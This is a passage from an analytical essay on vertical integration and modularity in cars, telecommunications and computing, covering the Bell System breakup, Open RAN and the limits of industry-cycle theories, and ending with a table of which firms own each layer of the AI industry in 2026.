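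Modularity and outsourcing began as separate ideas. In the 1980s Fiat started building large sections of its cars on side lines inside its own factory, which made automation easier and let workers test each section before installing it. Once the work was physically separate, Fiat could easily pass it to a supplier with lower wages. Ford began with outsourcing and had suppliers set up near its plants to deliver bulky items such as seats and instrument panels. By the late 1990s most Western carmakers treated modularity and outsourcing as one plan.

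Some of the theories behind this plan came from business schools. Daniel Whitney, Fine's co-author, visited one of the big American carmakers in 2000 and learned that it required its engineers to read *Design Rules*, by Baldwin and Kim Clark, and Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Baldwin later recalled that she and Clark had worried more about carmakers losing power to suppliers, as computer makers had lost it to Intel, than about whether their framework suited cars.

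GM spun off its parts divisions as Delphi in 1999, and Ford did the same with Visteon in 2000. Other suppliers merged to make whole modules. The number of suppliers with annual sales of more than $10 billion rose from three in 1992 to ten in 2004.

These modules were not modular in Ulrich's sense. MacDuffie traces the problem to the factory, where a module meant a section that workers could install in one piece. An instrument panel may arrive as a single unit, but it contains parts of the electrical, heating and safety systems, which extend into other parts of the car. A change to any of these systems can require a new panel.

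Suppliers expected to charge more for complete modules, but carmakers saw little extra value in assembly. The suppliers then asked for more design work, hoping to develop standard components they could sell to every carmaker. The carmakers' engineers doubted the suppliers' abilities and often repeated their design work, which removed much of the benefit of outsourcing it. Purchasing managers worried that a supplier they could not easily replace would use its position to demand better terms. Fiat's engineers feared that suppliers would not share technology they had developed for competitors. Unions objected to the loss of jobs.

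Fiat had dropped the strategy by 2001, and by 2005 was returning the design of its core products to its own engineers. Ford closed its modularity task force in 2003. Carmakers also reversed course on seats. In 2005 they bought about 70 per cent of their seats as complete units from one supplier. Ten years later they bought about 70 per cent as separate components and hired another firm to assemble them.

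The carmakers took back control of design but continued to outsource production. Ford reacquired 23 plants and offices from Visteon in 2005, when Visteon was in financial difficulty, but the two companies stayed separate. Carmakers did not need to own their suppliers to control them. One Fiat engineer told the researchers that the company could be "tougher and more rigid with a supplier" than with its own factories. Between 1984 and 2004 carmakers kept at least 70 per cent of the value in the industry, even though they gave up much of the manufacturing.

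Hyundai made the most progress with modules. The original plan had been to give the work to independent specialists, but Hyundai's main partner was Mobis, a supplier created from its own parts subsidiaries and still closely tied to it.

### Why carmakers could turn back

Carmakers regained control of the car within a few years, whereas IBM never regained control of the PC. Jacobides and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the car industry's lack of standard interfaces. It has only a few, such as the fittings for tyres, spark plugs and fuel nozzles. Suppliers therefore had to invest in equipment for each customer's designs and couldn't build a compatible Ford the way Compaq had built a compatible PC.

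Cars also have more interacting parts than PCs. Handling, noise and crash safety depend on the whole vehicle, so somebody has to design its parts to work together. The law gives carmakers a strong reason to keep this job. They must certify that the vehicle meets safety and emissions rules, they organise recalls, and they bear most of the liability for defects. A carmaker that no longer understood its components would still be responsible for them. Suppliers didn't want to take on certification.

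Carmakers also controlled access to customers through their brands and dealers. Few people choose a car because of who made its instrument panel, while many PC buyers cared about Intel and Microsoft. And car models last four to six years, so the doubters had time to change their companies' plans before suppliers became too powerful.

The evidence for this account is unusually good because the researchers conducted most of their interviews between 1998 and 2003, before anyone knew how the attempt to copy the PC would end. They visited nine carmakers and many suppliers, although not Volkswagen. But all the proposed causes favoured the carmakers, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. Legal liability alone might have kept carmakers in charge even if their cars had been fully modular.

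### Electric cars as a second test

Electric cars revived the comparison with PCs. A petrol car's engine and transmission can have more than 1,000 components, while the equivalent parts of an electric car have a few hundred, not counting individual battery cells. Many analysts concluded that electric cars would be modular. They expected battery makers to become as powerful as Intel, and contract manufacturers to assemble cars for companies without factories.

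MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024), in *Revisiting Disruption*, reply that these analysts counted the wrong thing. They cite research that used a design structure matrix, a table that lists a product's parts along both its rows and its columns and marks every pair in which one part affects the other. The electric drivetrain was indeed more modular than a petrol one, but the whole electric car had more dependencies than a petrol car, because almost everything that uses energy now interacts with the battery.

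Weight is a good example. Suppose that every extra kilogram in a car requires another 0.2 kilograms of battery to maintain the car's range. If a new seat design adds 100 kilograms, the car needs 20 kilograms more battery, which in turn requires another 4 kilograms, and so on. The total increase is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 125 kilograms. Heating and air conditioning also reduce range, so their designers have to work closely with the battery's designers. Established carmakers are good at this kind of coordination.

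The market leaders were highly integrated. Tesla makes its own motors and battery packs and casts large sections of its cars' underbodies in single pieces, but it buys most of its battery cells from companies such as Panasonic and CATL. BYD began as a battery maker and entered the car business by buying the Chinese carmaker Qinchuan. It makes its own battery cells and motors, and many of its chips. Analysts at the bank UBS took apart a BYD Seal in 2023 and estimated that BYD had made about 75 per cent of its components.

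In 2025 BYD sold about 2.26 million fully electric cars and overtook Tesla, which delivered about 1.64 million. BYD's total sales were about 4.6 million vehicles, roughly half of them plug-in hybrids. The forecasters were right that a battery maker could become a leading company in the industry, but BYD did it by making whole cars rather than selling a standard battery to other carmakers.

The battery layer is also concentrated. In 2022 CATL had 34 per cent of the world market, and the four largest producers had 77 per cent. But MacDuffie and colleagues found no sign that battery suppliers were taking control of the car industry. A director at one of the five largest suppliers told them that the company already had enough problems with demanding customers, fierce competition and unstable supply chains.

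MacDuffie and colleagues use this evidence to criticise the theory of disruption, which Christensen made famous. In the popular version of the theory, established firms respond too slowly to a new technology and newcomers displace them. They argue that established carmakers can instead absorb new technology by buying start-ups, forming alliances and doing their own research. Carmakers published more than 62,000 patents related to electric vehicles between 2002 and 2020, including more than 27,000 from Toyota.

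This argument is more convincing about how firms build electric cars than about which firms will succeed. Toyota had the most patents but was slow to sell fully electric cars, and the two market leaders, Tesla and BYD, were newcomers to the car industry. In December 2025 Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges as it cut back its electric plans, although weak American demand and policy changes were partly responsible. The researchers' interviews also came overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe, while China makes most of the world's electric cars.

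Integration may also be a temporary response to a technology that engineers are still learning about. If so, electric cars could become more modular once their designs settle. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones for Apple, is betting on this. It started a consortium, with more than 2,700 members by early 2024, to develop a standard chassis that contains the battery and motors and can carry different bodies. In 2025 Foxconn agreed to sell the Ohio car factory it had bought three years earlier, but it also signed a preliminary deal to supply an electric model to Mitsubishi Motors. The phone maker Xiaomi, a plausible customer for a contract manufacturer, instead built its own car factory in Beijing and delivered more than 400,000 cars in 2025.

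## Telecommunications: a structure broken up by law

For most of the twentieth century, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) supplied nearly every part of American telephone service. It owned the operating companies that ran local networks, the Long Lines department that connected cities, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories. Together they formed the Bell System, which employed about a million people in 1974. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts the system's share at more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long distance and 82 per cent of telephone equipment. States regulated its local service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated long distance.

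AT&T defended this structure on engineering grounds, arguing that the network worked as a single machine. A badly made device on one line could disturb the rest, and if many firms supplied the parts, nobody would be clearly responsible for a fault.

AT&T's cost argument depended on how it priced calls. To keep service affordable everywhere, it charged the same rate for busy and quiet routes of the same length. Suppose a call costs 10 cents to carry on a busy route and 50 cents on a quiet one, and nine calls in ten are on busy routes. A uniform rate of 14 cents would cover the average cost. In what AT&T called creamskimming, a competitor could serve only the busy routes, charge 12 cents and make a profit, leaving AT&T with calls that cost 50 cents and sold for 14.

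AT&T also argued that Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor, owed its record to integration, because its researchers worked with both a manufacturer and the companies that used the equipment. The federal judge Harold Greene found "considerable merit" in this argument in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983), his opinion on the company's breakup. He was less convinced by the creamskimming argument, since the FCC had never directly forbidden AT&T to charge different rates on different routes.

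### Patents, then telephones

The US government first sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T in 1949. The Defense Department lobbied against the separation, at one point with a letter that AT&T had written for it. A 1956 consent decree settled the suit and let AT&T keep Western Electric, but required AT&T to stay out of unregulated businesses and license its patents to anyone, with no royalties on the existing ones.

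The decree released 7,820 patents but did not open any interface in the telephone network. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' inventions building on Bell patents increased by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small firms, but only outside telecommunications equipment. A newcomer could use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but Bell's operating companies would neither buy it nor connect it. The decree did more for semiconductors, and Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with helping the independent chip industry start.

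The interface between the network and the customer's equipment opened first. AT&T's terms of service banned any attachment the telephone company had not supplied. In 1956 a court overruled the ban for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. AT&T then rewrote its rules but still prohibited devices that connected its network to another system.

AT&T banned the Carterfone, a device that linked telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in its cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. The Texas inventor Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. The FCC struck down the ban in 1968. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) explained for the commission that AT&T could refuse devices that caused harm and could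 set reasonable technical standards, but could not refuse a device just because somebody else had made it. If AT&T improved the network and changed its standards, owners of older devices would have to modify them or stop using them. Technical standards could therefore protect the network without one company owning both the network and the devices attached to it.

AT&T complied by requiring customers to connect other firms' equipment through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Greene described evidence that these devices were overpriced and slow to arrive, and that identical equipment from AT&T didn't need them. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced them with a certification system, which let any manufacturer register a telephone, answering machine or modem and sell it to plug into a standard socket. AT&T had predicted damage to the network but could not prove any at trial.

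### Long distance and the 1984 breakup

Long-distance competition began with microwave radio, which could carry calls between towers without a cable. In 1969 the FCC let a small company, MCI, build a microwave route between Chicago and St Louis for business customers. MCI still needed AT&T's local Bell lines to reach those customers, and AT&T refused competitors some of these connections until the FCC ordered it to provide them in 1974. When MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls the next year, the FCC tried to stop it, but the courts overruled the commission.

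In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, and the trial began in 1981. The government argued that AT&T used its local networks, which every competitor had to pass through, to protect its long-distance and equipment businesses. The two sides settled in January 1982. Judge Greene required some changes before entering the final decree, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), in August.

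On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies known as the Baby Bells. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The Justice Department had at times considered separating the manufacturing and research arms instead. Greene thought this would have been worse, because AT&T would have kept its local bottleneck and its reason to misuse it, while its researchers would have lost their ties to manufacturing and service. He also doubted that rules alone would work, since former FCC officials had testified that the commission could not enforce its existing ones.

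The decree opened the interface between local and long-distance networks. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. The decree also barred them from offering long-distance service and from making equipment, so they had no business of their own to favour in either market. MCI's customers, who had needed to dial a local number and an access code before each call, could now choose MCI as their regular carrier and dial normally. Sprint and many smaller companies competed on the same terms. AT&T put its share of long-distance revenue at about 77 per cent in 1981, and that share fell below half by the end of the 1990s.

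Western Electric's competitors gained too. Its share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies it did not work on. They estimate that the breakup increased American patenting in Bell's fields by 19 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Patenting by Bell's successors fell by 24 per cent, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but research spending in the industry also rose.

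The 1956 settlement made Bell's patents free, but this did little for telecommunications innovation while Bell controlled access to customers. Innovation grew after the second settlement broke up Bell and removed that control. The gain came at least partly from opening access to customers rather than from specialisation itself.

### The 1996 Act and recombination

The limits on the Baby Bells were never meant to be permanent. Appeals court judge Stephen Williams noted that the Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether they were still needed. In its *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree*, the department later asked Greene's court to let one of the companies, Ameritech, try offering long-distance service in a limited area once it faced real local competition.

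Congress applied a similar bargain nationally in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act opened local networks by requiring established local companies to connect with competitors and lease them parts of the network, such as the wire into a customer's home, at regulated prices. In return, a Baby Bell could sell long distance in its own region after satisfying a 14-point checklist. Bell Atlantic was the first to qualify, in New York in December 1999. New local companies, cable operators and the long-distance carriers entered local service, and by the end of 2004 competitors had nearly a fifth of American telephone lines.

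Most of the mergers that followed joined companies in the same layer, but the best-known ones joined different layers.

| Merger | Completed | What it joined |
|---|---|---|
| SBC and Pacific Telesis | 1997 | Two local companies |
| Bell Atlantic and NYNEX | 1997 | Two local companies |
| SBC and Ameritech | 1999 | Two local companies |
| Bell Atlantic and GTE, forming Verizon | 2000 | Mainly two local companies |
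| Qwest and US West | 2000 | A long-distance and a local company |
| SBC and AT&T | 2005 | A local and a long-distance company |
| Verizon and MCI | 2006 | A local and a long-distance company |
| AT&T and BellSouth | 2006 | Mainly two local companies |

SBC, originally Southwestern Bell and one of the seven Baby Bells, bought its former parent, AT&T, for about $16 billion and took its name. By the end of 2006, three companies owned the seven original regional networks, with four belonging to AT&T, two to Verizon and one to Qwest. If the seven networks had been equal in size and served one national market, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would have risen from about 1,430 to 4,290. But the regional companies served different areas, and a household in Chicago had never been able to choose between Ameritech and Pacific Telesis, so the mergers removed potential competitors more than existing ones.

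The purchases of AT&T and MCI reversed the main separation of 1984. They were not purely vertical, because both long-distance companies also owned local connections to office buildings. The Justice Department made the buyers give up connections to hundreds of buildings where the merging companies overlapped.

This was only a partial return to the old Bell System. In 1996 AT&T had spun off its equipment business, including most of Bell Laboratories, as Lucent, without a court order. The Baby Bells were Lucent's natural customers, but they were about to compete with AT&T and didn't want to buy from a rival. Neither the new AT&T nor Verizon went back to making network equipment. MIT Sloan's slides label Verizon as returning to a vertical and integral structure, but that description applies only to its services, not its equipment.

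### Law and technology

Law helped hold the Bell System together before it broke the company up. Regulators protected local monopolies, and for years the FCC answered questions about attachments by citing AT&T's ban without asking whether the ban was valid. Law also helped the industry recombine. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the FCC's leasing rules. AT&T, which had used leased lines to sell local service, soon stopped seeking new residential customers, and six months later SBC agreed to buy it.

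Technology determined where competition was practical. Microwave radio let a small firm build a long-distance route, but nobody in the 1970s had a cheap way to run a second wire to every home. Later, mobile plans with nationwide calling and cheap internet calls made long distance hard to sell as a separate service. The 2005 and 2006 mergers therefore partly absorbed a layer that was disappearing.

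Germany had much the same technology, but when it opened all telephone service to competition in 1998, it let Deutsche Telekom keep both its local and long-distance networks. Competitors still entered the long-distance market because the law gave them access to Deutsche Telekom's local lines. Technology made competition possible in both countries, but it didn't require a breakup. American law determined when the industry broke up and which layers separated.

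### Open RAN

Mobile operators have more recently tried to open an interface without a court order. A mobile network consists of a core, which identifies users and routes their traffic, and a radio access network (RAN), the base stations that communicate with phones. In a base station, a radio unit sends and receives signals, and a baseband unit does most of the digital processing. Operators have normally bought both units from one supplier, whose version of the link between them was incompatible with other firms' products.

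In 2018 a group of operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to write common specifications. The most important is open fronthaul, which defines how the radio and baseband units divide the processing and exchange data. Other specifications let outside software adjust the network, for example to save power. Western governments supported the effort after excluding the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE from many networks, which left operators with even fewer choices. The United States created a $1.5 billion fund for open networks but did not require operators to mix suppliers.

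Mixing suppliers is difficult because the two units must stay synchronised to within a tiny fraction of a second. With advanced antennas that have dozens of elements, the units must also work together to aim the signal at each phone. An operator with three radio suppliers and two baseband suppliers has six combinations to test, and must test three of them again whenever one baseband supplier updates its software. If calls drop, each supplier can blame the other. AT&T's warning about divided responsibility, which was weak when applied to the Carterfone, is much stronger here.

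Most operators that have adopted the open interface still buy from one supplier. *Open Network Index* (Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel, 2026) surveyed 50 large operators between March and May 2026. Twenty-four per cent had installed Open RAN from a single established supplier, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. Only 8 per cent had a multi-vendor version, the same as in 2025, and the share planning one within two years had fallen from 34 to 24 per cent. Dell, the survey's partner, sells hardware for open networks and so had little reason to understate their success.

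AT&T's Open RAN programme, for example, has so far made it more dependent on one supplier. AT&T gave Ericsson a five-year contract worth about $14 billion, as Telecompetitor reports, and has been replacing Nokia's equipment with Ericsson's. By March 2026 more than half of its traffic ran on what AT&T (2026) calls "open-capable" hardware, meaning equipment designed to support open architectures over time. AT&T has also made a call on its commercial network that combined Ericsson basebands with radios from Fujitsu's subsidiary 1Finity.

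Rakuten Mobile in Japan mixes equipment from different suppliers, and it began adding 1Finity radios in 2026. Rakuten built its network from scratch, so it had no older equipment to accommodate. The American company EchoStar did the same but began shutting its network down after agreeing in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum. The FCC had been questioning how EchoStar used that spectrum, so the closure is weak evidence that the technology failed.

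The RAN market remains highly concentrated. Its five largest suppliers, Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, had 96 per cent of revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 95 per cent in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2025). The top five had not changed in early 2026. Tomás (2026), in *Dell’Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand*, reports that the firm expects multi-vendor networks to make up less than 5 per cent of the market by 2030, compared with up to 10 per cent in its previous forecast. Dell'Oro still expects open fronthaul to spread among the large suppliers outside China, according to ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued* (2026). An open interface gives operators the option to switch radios later, which may help them negotiate even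 if they never switch.

Operators do mix suppliers in the core. Among surveyed operators that had launched a standalone 5G core, the newest type, 73 per cent used more than one supplier, up from 54 per cent in 2025. Core functions are mostly software on ordinary servers and don't need the precise timing that links a radio to its baseband. The same companies buy the core and the RAN under the same laws, so the difference between the two probably comes mainly from technology and the cost of integration.

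## Whether the four industries show a regular cycle

All four industries have disaggregated at some point, and three of them have since partly reintegrated. Apple and the cloud companies now design their own processors, carmakers took back the design of their cars, and local telephone companies bought the long-distance carriers. In a regular cycle, similar causes would produce similar changes at similar intervals. In the table, a turn is any clear change in how much of the work the leading firms did themselves.

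| Industry | Starting form | What triggered each change | Interface that made separation possible | Time between turns | Concentration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Makers bought their components | Transistors and integrated circuits (towards integration); IBM's hurry to launch the PC (away); custom processors (partly back) | System/360's standard connections, then the PC's bus and BIOS | About 21 and 29 years | Near-monopoly in PC operating systems, but nearly 100 makers of circuit boards |
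| Semiconductors | Integrated | Rising factory costs and the first pure-play foundry (away) | Public design rules, then process design kits | One turn in about 60 years | TSMC has 75% of pure-play foundry revenue |
| Cars | Assemblers bought their parts | Ford's new machines (towards); yearly models (away); profits on spare parts (probably back); imitation of the PC (away); modules that did not work (back) | Only a few standard fittings | About 4 to 60 years | Carmakers kept at least 70% of the industry's value |
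| Telecommunications | Integrated monopoly | Regulators and courts (away); the 1996 Act and the decline of separate long-distance service (partly back) | Standard telephone socket and equal connections for long-distance carriers | 21 years | Three owners for the seven regional networks |

Of the four industries, computers come closest to a regular cycle. IBM was making components by about 1960, it bought most of the PC's parts in 1981, and Apple put its own processor into the iPad in 2010. These events are about 20 and 30 years apart, but the intervals depend on which dates are chosen. Specialists did not dominate the industry until about 1995, and counting from then instead of 1981 makes the intervals about 35 and 15 years.

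The car industry turned towards integration in about 1910, away from it in 1927, probably back in the late 1930s, away again in 1999 and back in about 2003. The intervals between these turns are irregular. They average 23 years, close to the 21 years in telecommunications, but a forecast based on that average would have missed each later turn by more than five years.

The changes also depended on one another, so the four industries are not separate trials of the same process. Carmakers disaggregated in 1999 partly because they were copying the PC industry. Apple could return to designing processors because foundries had separated manufacturing from design, so disaggregation in chips helped integration in computers.

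### Other paths an industry can take

The management scholar Constance Helfat worked with Miguel Campo-Rembado to explain why some firms stay integrated through a specialised phase. In 2015, she identified ten contextual factors that affect vertical structure and seven paths that an industry can follow, only some of which are cycles. An industry that never separates, or that separates once and stays separated, has not completed a cycle.

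Four industries are far too few to separate the effects of ten factors. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations.

Aluminium is one of Helfat's cases. The company that became Alcoa began smelting in Pittsburgh in 1888. At first it bought its alumina, the refined ore, but it soon owned mines, a refinery, power plants and factories that made finished goods. Hold-up was one reason, because engineers design a refinery for a particular ore and it works poorly with others. Alcoa was the only American smelter until 1941. After the war the government sold its wartime plants to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended the monopoly. Both were integrated too, so the industry became less concentrated but stayed vertically integrated. Alcoa did not separate its mines, refineries and smelters from most of its manufacturing business until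 2016.

Chemical companies were re-integrating while computer and chip companies were specialising. Macher and Mowery trace the difference to the technology and markets of each industry and to the strategies of its leading firms. If they are right, even a correct theory of why chip companies specialised would have given the wrong forecast for chemicals.

An industry can also hold both forms at once, in which case calling the whole industry "modular" or "integral" describes only some of its firms. strategy+business' *Are You Modular or Integral?* compares Chrysler and Mercedes in the 1990s. Chrysler let suppliers develop whole systems, such as brakes and climate control, with little supervision. Mercedes had its suppliers' engineers work side by side with its own. Both companies prospered until Mercedes's parent, Daimler-Benz, bought Chrysler for $36 billion in 1998 and tried to combine them.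 The article blames incompatible designs and supply chains for the trouble that followed, including Chrysler's $5.8 billion loss in 2001. That explanation is hard to confirm because mergers of large companies fail for many other reasons, but the earlier success of both companies is not in doubt. Kapoor found the same coexistence among chip makers.

### Fine's statements from 2003

Charles Fine applied his double helix to current cases, so it can be checked. According to MIT Sloan slides from spring 2003, "Today's Verizon is going back" to a vertical and integral structure, while the car industry is going back to a horizontal and modular one. Each statement is a claim about both ownership and architecture.

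Fine was partly right about ownership in telecommunications. Local and long-distance service came back under common ownership, but neither Verizon nor the new AT&T went back to making network equipment. The architecture did not become integral, since customers can still plug in any certified telephone and operators increasingly mix suppliers in the core of the network. The ownership claim was also fairly easy to make, because Verizon was already selling long-distance service in 2003.

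Fine's forecast for cars was again partly right about ownership and wrong about architecture. Carmakers continued to outsource production, but they were already giving up on modules when he made the slides. The same slides include reasons to doubt the forecast. One slide, adapted from MacDuffie, is titled "A Car is not a Computer!!" and classes the car as integral. It lists about 50 components and 24 hours of testing for a PC, compared with about 4,000 components and 12 months of validation for a car.

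A lenient judge could give Fine half credit for each industry, though a strict one would give him none. Both claims about architecture failed because the double helix model assumes that ownership and architecture change together, and they did not in either industry.

Fine (2004), in *Value Chain Dynamics*, repeated both statements unchanged the following May. The slide was gone from the course by September 2010, though dropping a slide is not a retraction. Fine (2010), in *Value Chain Dynamics*, kept the double helix and still classed cars as integral, but listed the outcome in telecommunications as "Wireless success; wireline TBD". He had also added regulation to the forces that set an industry's pace, which in 2003 were technology, customers and the complexity of the system. The model with regulation added fits what happened to the Bell System better than the original did.

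A third forecast from the same group did better. Weinstein (2004), in *Power Management as a System-Level Inhibitor of Modularity*, a thesis supervised by Fine's co-author Daniel Whitney, argued that laptops would push computers back towards integration. Parts that exchange only information can do so at very low power, so they hardly disturb one another and engineers can design them separately. Parts that exchange a lot of power affect one another, both directly and through the heat they produce. As processors became hotter and customers wanted longer battery life, Weinstein expected the parts of a laptop to affect one another more, as they do in an engine.

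Weinstein was right about the direction of change, at least for Apple, whose laptops now combine processor and memory in one package. But he expected Intel to lead the change, and Apple made it by dropping Intel. Most other laptops still contain parts from several firms. He based his forecast on a physical cause measurable in watts, so it did not depend on a cycle.

### Fast industries as fruit flies

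In *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design*, Fine (1996) proposed using fast-changing industries such as electronics to build models for slower ones such as cars and aircraft. Biologists use fruit flies in the same way, because they can watch many generations in a short time and then apply what they learn to slower species. Fine called an industry's rate of change its clockspeed. Intel, for instance, expected a billion-dollar chip factory to be nearly obsolete in four years, while Ford ran productive plants that were twenty years old.

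Results from fruit flies carry over to mammals because both inherited the same basic genetic machinery, but nobody has shown that electronics and cars share an equivalent mechanism. Electronics may even change quickly because its products are easy to divide into modules. If so, a sample of fast-changing industries would contain too many that disaggregate easily, and generalizing from it would roughly repeat the mistake carmakers made when they copied the PC.

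Some evidence suggests that slow and fast industries differ in more than speed. *The effect of industry clockspeed on supply chain co‐ordination* found that vertical information systems, one way firms coordinate their work, played a substantial role at medium clockspeeds but only a limited one at low and high clockspeeds. A researcher who studied only fast industries would have missed this pattern.

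Clockspeed is also hard to define. Fine conceded in 1996 that it may change over an industry's life and may not be well defined for a whole industry, since an aircraft combines an airframe, engines and electronics that develop at different rates. Ribbonfarm's *Clockspeed and Business Genetics Reconsidered* (2007) says Fine's later book leaves readers unsure whether the rate refers to the life of a product, a component or a company. It suggests using the median time between major changes in the supply chain. That would settle how to measure clockspeed, but the claim that fast industries restructure more often would then be true by definition.

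Fine ranks the chip industry as evolving faster than the car industry. But the car industry has switched between integration and disaggregation about five times in 130 years, or about once every 26 years, while the chip industry has switched once in about 60 years.

Even the computer industry, the best example of a fast-changing "fruit fly" industry, had completed only half a cycle when Fine described it. *Clockspeed based Strategies for Supply Chain Design* presents the industry's history in the 1980s and 1990s as "an entire cycle", but in those years it had only moved from a vertical to a horizontal structure. For the other half, the paper lists forces that would push firms back towards integration.

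### How little a count can prove

Somebody might still argue that four disaggregations in four industries must count for something. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, gives a rough idea of how much. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

With no cases, the estimate is one half. The rule assumes that every rate was equally likely beforehand, that the cases are independent and that they share the same rate. Industries do not meet these assumptions, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

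| How to count | Disaggregations | Cases | Estimate for the next industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four industries disaggregated | 4 | 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Cars count as a failure, because carmakers took design back | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Computers and chips also count as one case | 2 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Aluminium also counts, as an industry that stayed integrated | 2 | 4 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The estimate depends more on how the cases are counted than on the history. Treating computers and chips as one case is reasonable, because microprocessors drove the separation in both. Adding aluminium returns the estimate to what it would be with no evidence. But an analyst who waited until Alcoa split in 2016 could count aluminium as a success, which would raise the last figure to 0.67.

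The estimates are also very uncertain. For the third row, the rule's assumptions imply a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.90. People study these four industries largely because their structure changed dramatically, which biases any count upwards.

The discussion so far covers only disaggregation, but a cycle also requires a return to integration. The rule gives 2/6 = 0.33 if only telecommunications counts as having returned, and 0.67 if computers and cars count too. Neither number is strong evidence of a regular cycle.

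Studies with larger samples measure which firms integrate, not whether industries cycle. Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues (2010) found in data on British manufacturing plants that integration was more likely where the buying industry was technology-intensive, and less likely where the supplying industry was. Both patterns were stronger when the supplies made up a large share of the buyer's costs. Fresard, Hoberg and Phillips found that firms are less likely to be vertically integrated in industries that spend heavily on research, and more likely to be in industries with many patents. They interpret research spending as innovation still to come and patents as innovation already achieved. An industry could therefore move towards integration as its research succeeds, and away from it when a new round of research begins, with no fixed interval between the two.

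### Five conditions behind the turns

Five conditions explain the shifts between integration and disaggregation better than elapsed time does. Scholars identified these conditions after the outcomes were known, so they still need to be tested on industries whose outcomes are uncertain.

Stable interfaces make separation possible, but it can still take years. Integrated firms still led computing 21 years after System/360, and TSMC opened several years after Mead and Conway published their design rules. Separating without such interfaces is expensive. In the 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel sold factories to match the low costs of their competitor Cisco, but according to strategy+business, they did not make their switches modular. They kept the design work and its costs, and the savings came slowly.

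When products perform better than customers need, firms can accept the performance they lose by using standard interfaces. This explains the cheap PCs of the late 1990s well, but it is a poor explanation for IBM's decision to buy parts in 1981. The first PCs fell far short of what customers needed, and IBM bought parts to save time. Car buyers still notice differences in handling, noise and range, which gives carmakers a reason to keep designing the whole vehicle.

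Firms can outsource only when competent suppliers exist. IBM had such suppliers in 1981, but carmakers in the late 1990s doubted that theirs were competent. Chip designers had no reliable foundry until the Taiwanese government helped to pay for one, so the availability of suppliers can change quickly when somebody has a reason to change it. Better communication also helps, but it did not start the trend towards specialisation in chips. According to Macher, Mowery and Simcoe (2002), in *e-Business and Disintegration of the Semiconductor Industry Value Chain*, that trend began before firms had internet tools for doing business with one another.

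Rapid systemic innovation favours integration, or at least very close partnerships, as in Ford's early factories and at Tesla and BYD today. When changes slow down or stay within one stage, specialists catch up. Systemic innovation can speed up and slow down repeatedly, so it is the most likely source of anything that resembles a cycle, but its timing depends on inventions, which arrive irregularly.

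Law can override the other four factors. It protected the Bell System for decades and then broke it up, while Germany opened a similar network without a breakup. In cars, liability and certification rules keep the carmaker responsible however many parts it buys. Even a forecaster who fully understood the technology of these industries would have needed to know what judges and legislators would do.

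## Who owns the layers of the AI industry in 2026

Most of the large AI companies now own something in at least three of the industry's four layers, but none manufactures its own advanced chips. In the table, a company that "designs" chips pays a foundry to make them.

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPUs) and buys Nvidia's | Owns them and rents them out | Owns Gemini and Gemma | Owns Search and the Gemini assistant |
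| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium) and buys Nvidia's | Owns them and rents them out | Owns Nova and sells access to Anthropic's Claude | Owns Alexa |
| Microsoft | Designs its own (Maia) and buys Nvidia's | Owns them, rents them out and rents some from others | Owns some and buys access to OpenAI's | Owns Copilot |
| Meta | Designs some and buys Nvidia's | Owns most and rents some | Owns Llama and Muse Spark | Owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
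| Nvidia | Designs most of the world's AI processors | Owns a few and rents some | Owns Nemotron | Owns a few, such as software for game graphics |
| OpenAI | Designed Jalapeño and uses Nvidia's and AMD's | Mostly rents | Owns GPT | Owns ChatGPT and Codex |
| Anthropic | Uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's | Mostly rents | Owns Claude | Owns Claude Code |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Mainly buys Nvidia's | Owns them | Owns Grok | Owns Grok Build, formerly Cursor |
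| Alibaba | Designs some and buys others | Owns them and rents them out | Owns Qwen | Owns shopping and assistant apps |
| DeepSeek | Uses other firms' | Runs its own clusters | Owns DeepSeek | Owns a chatbot |
| Moonshot | Uses other firms' | Mostly rents | Owns Kimi | Owns a chatbot |

### Nvidia's customers design their own chips

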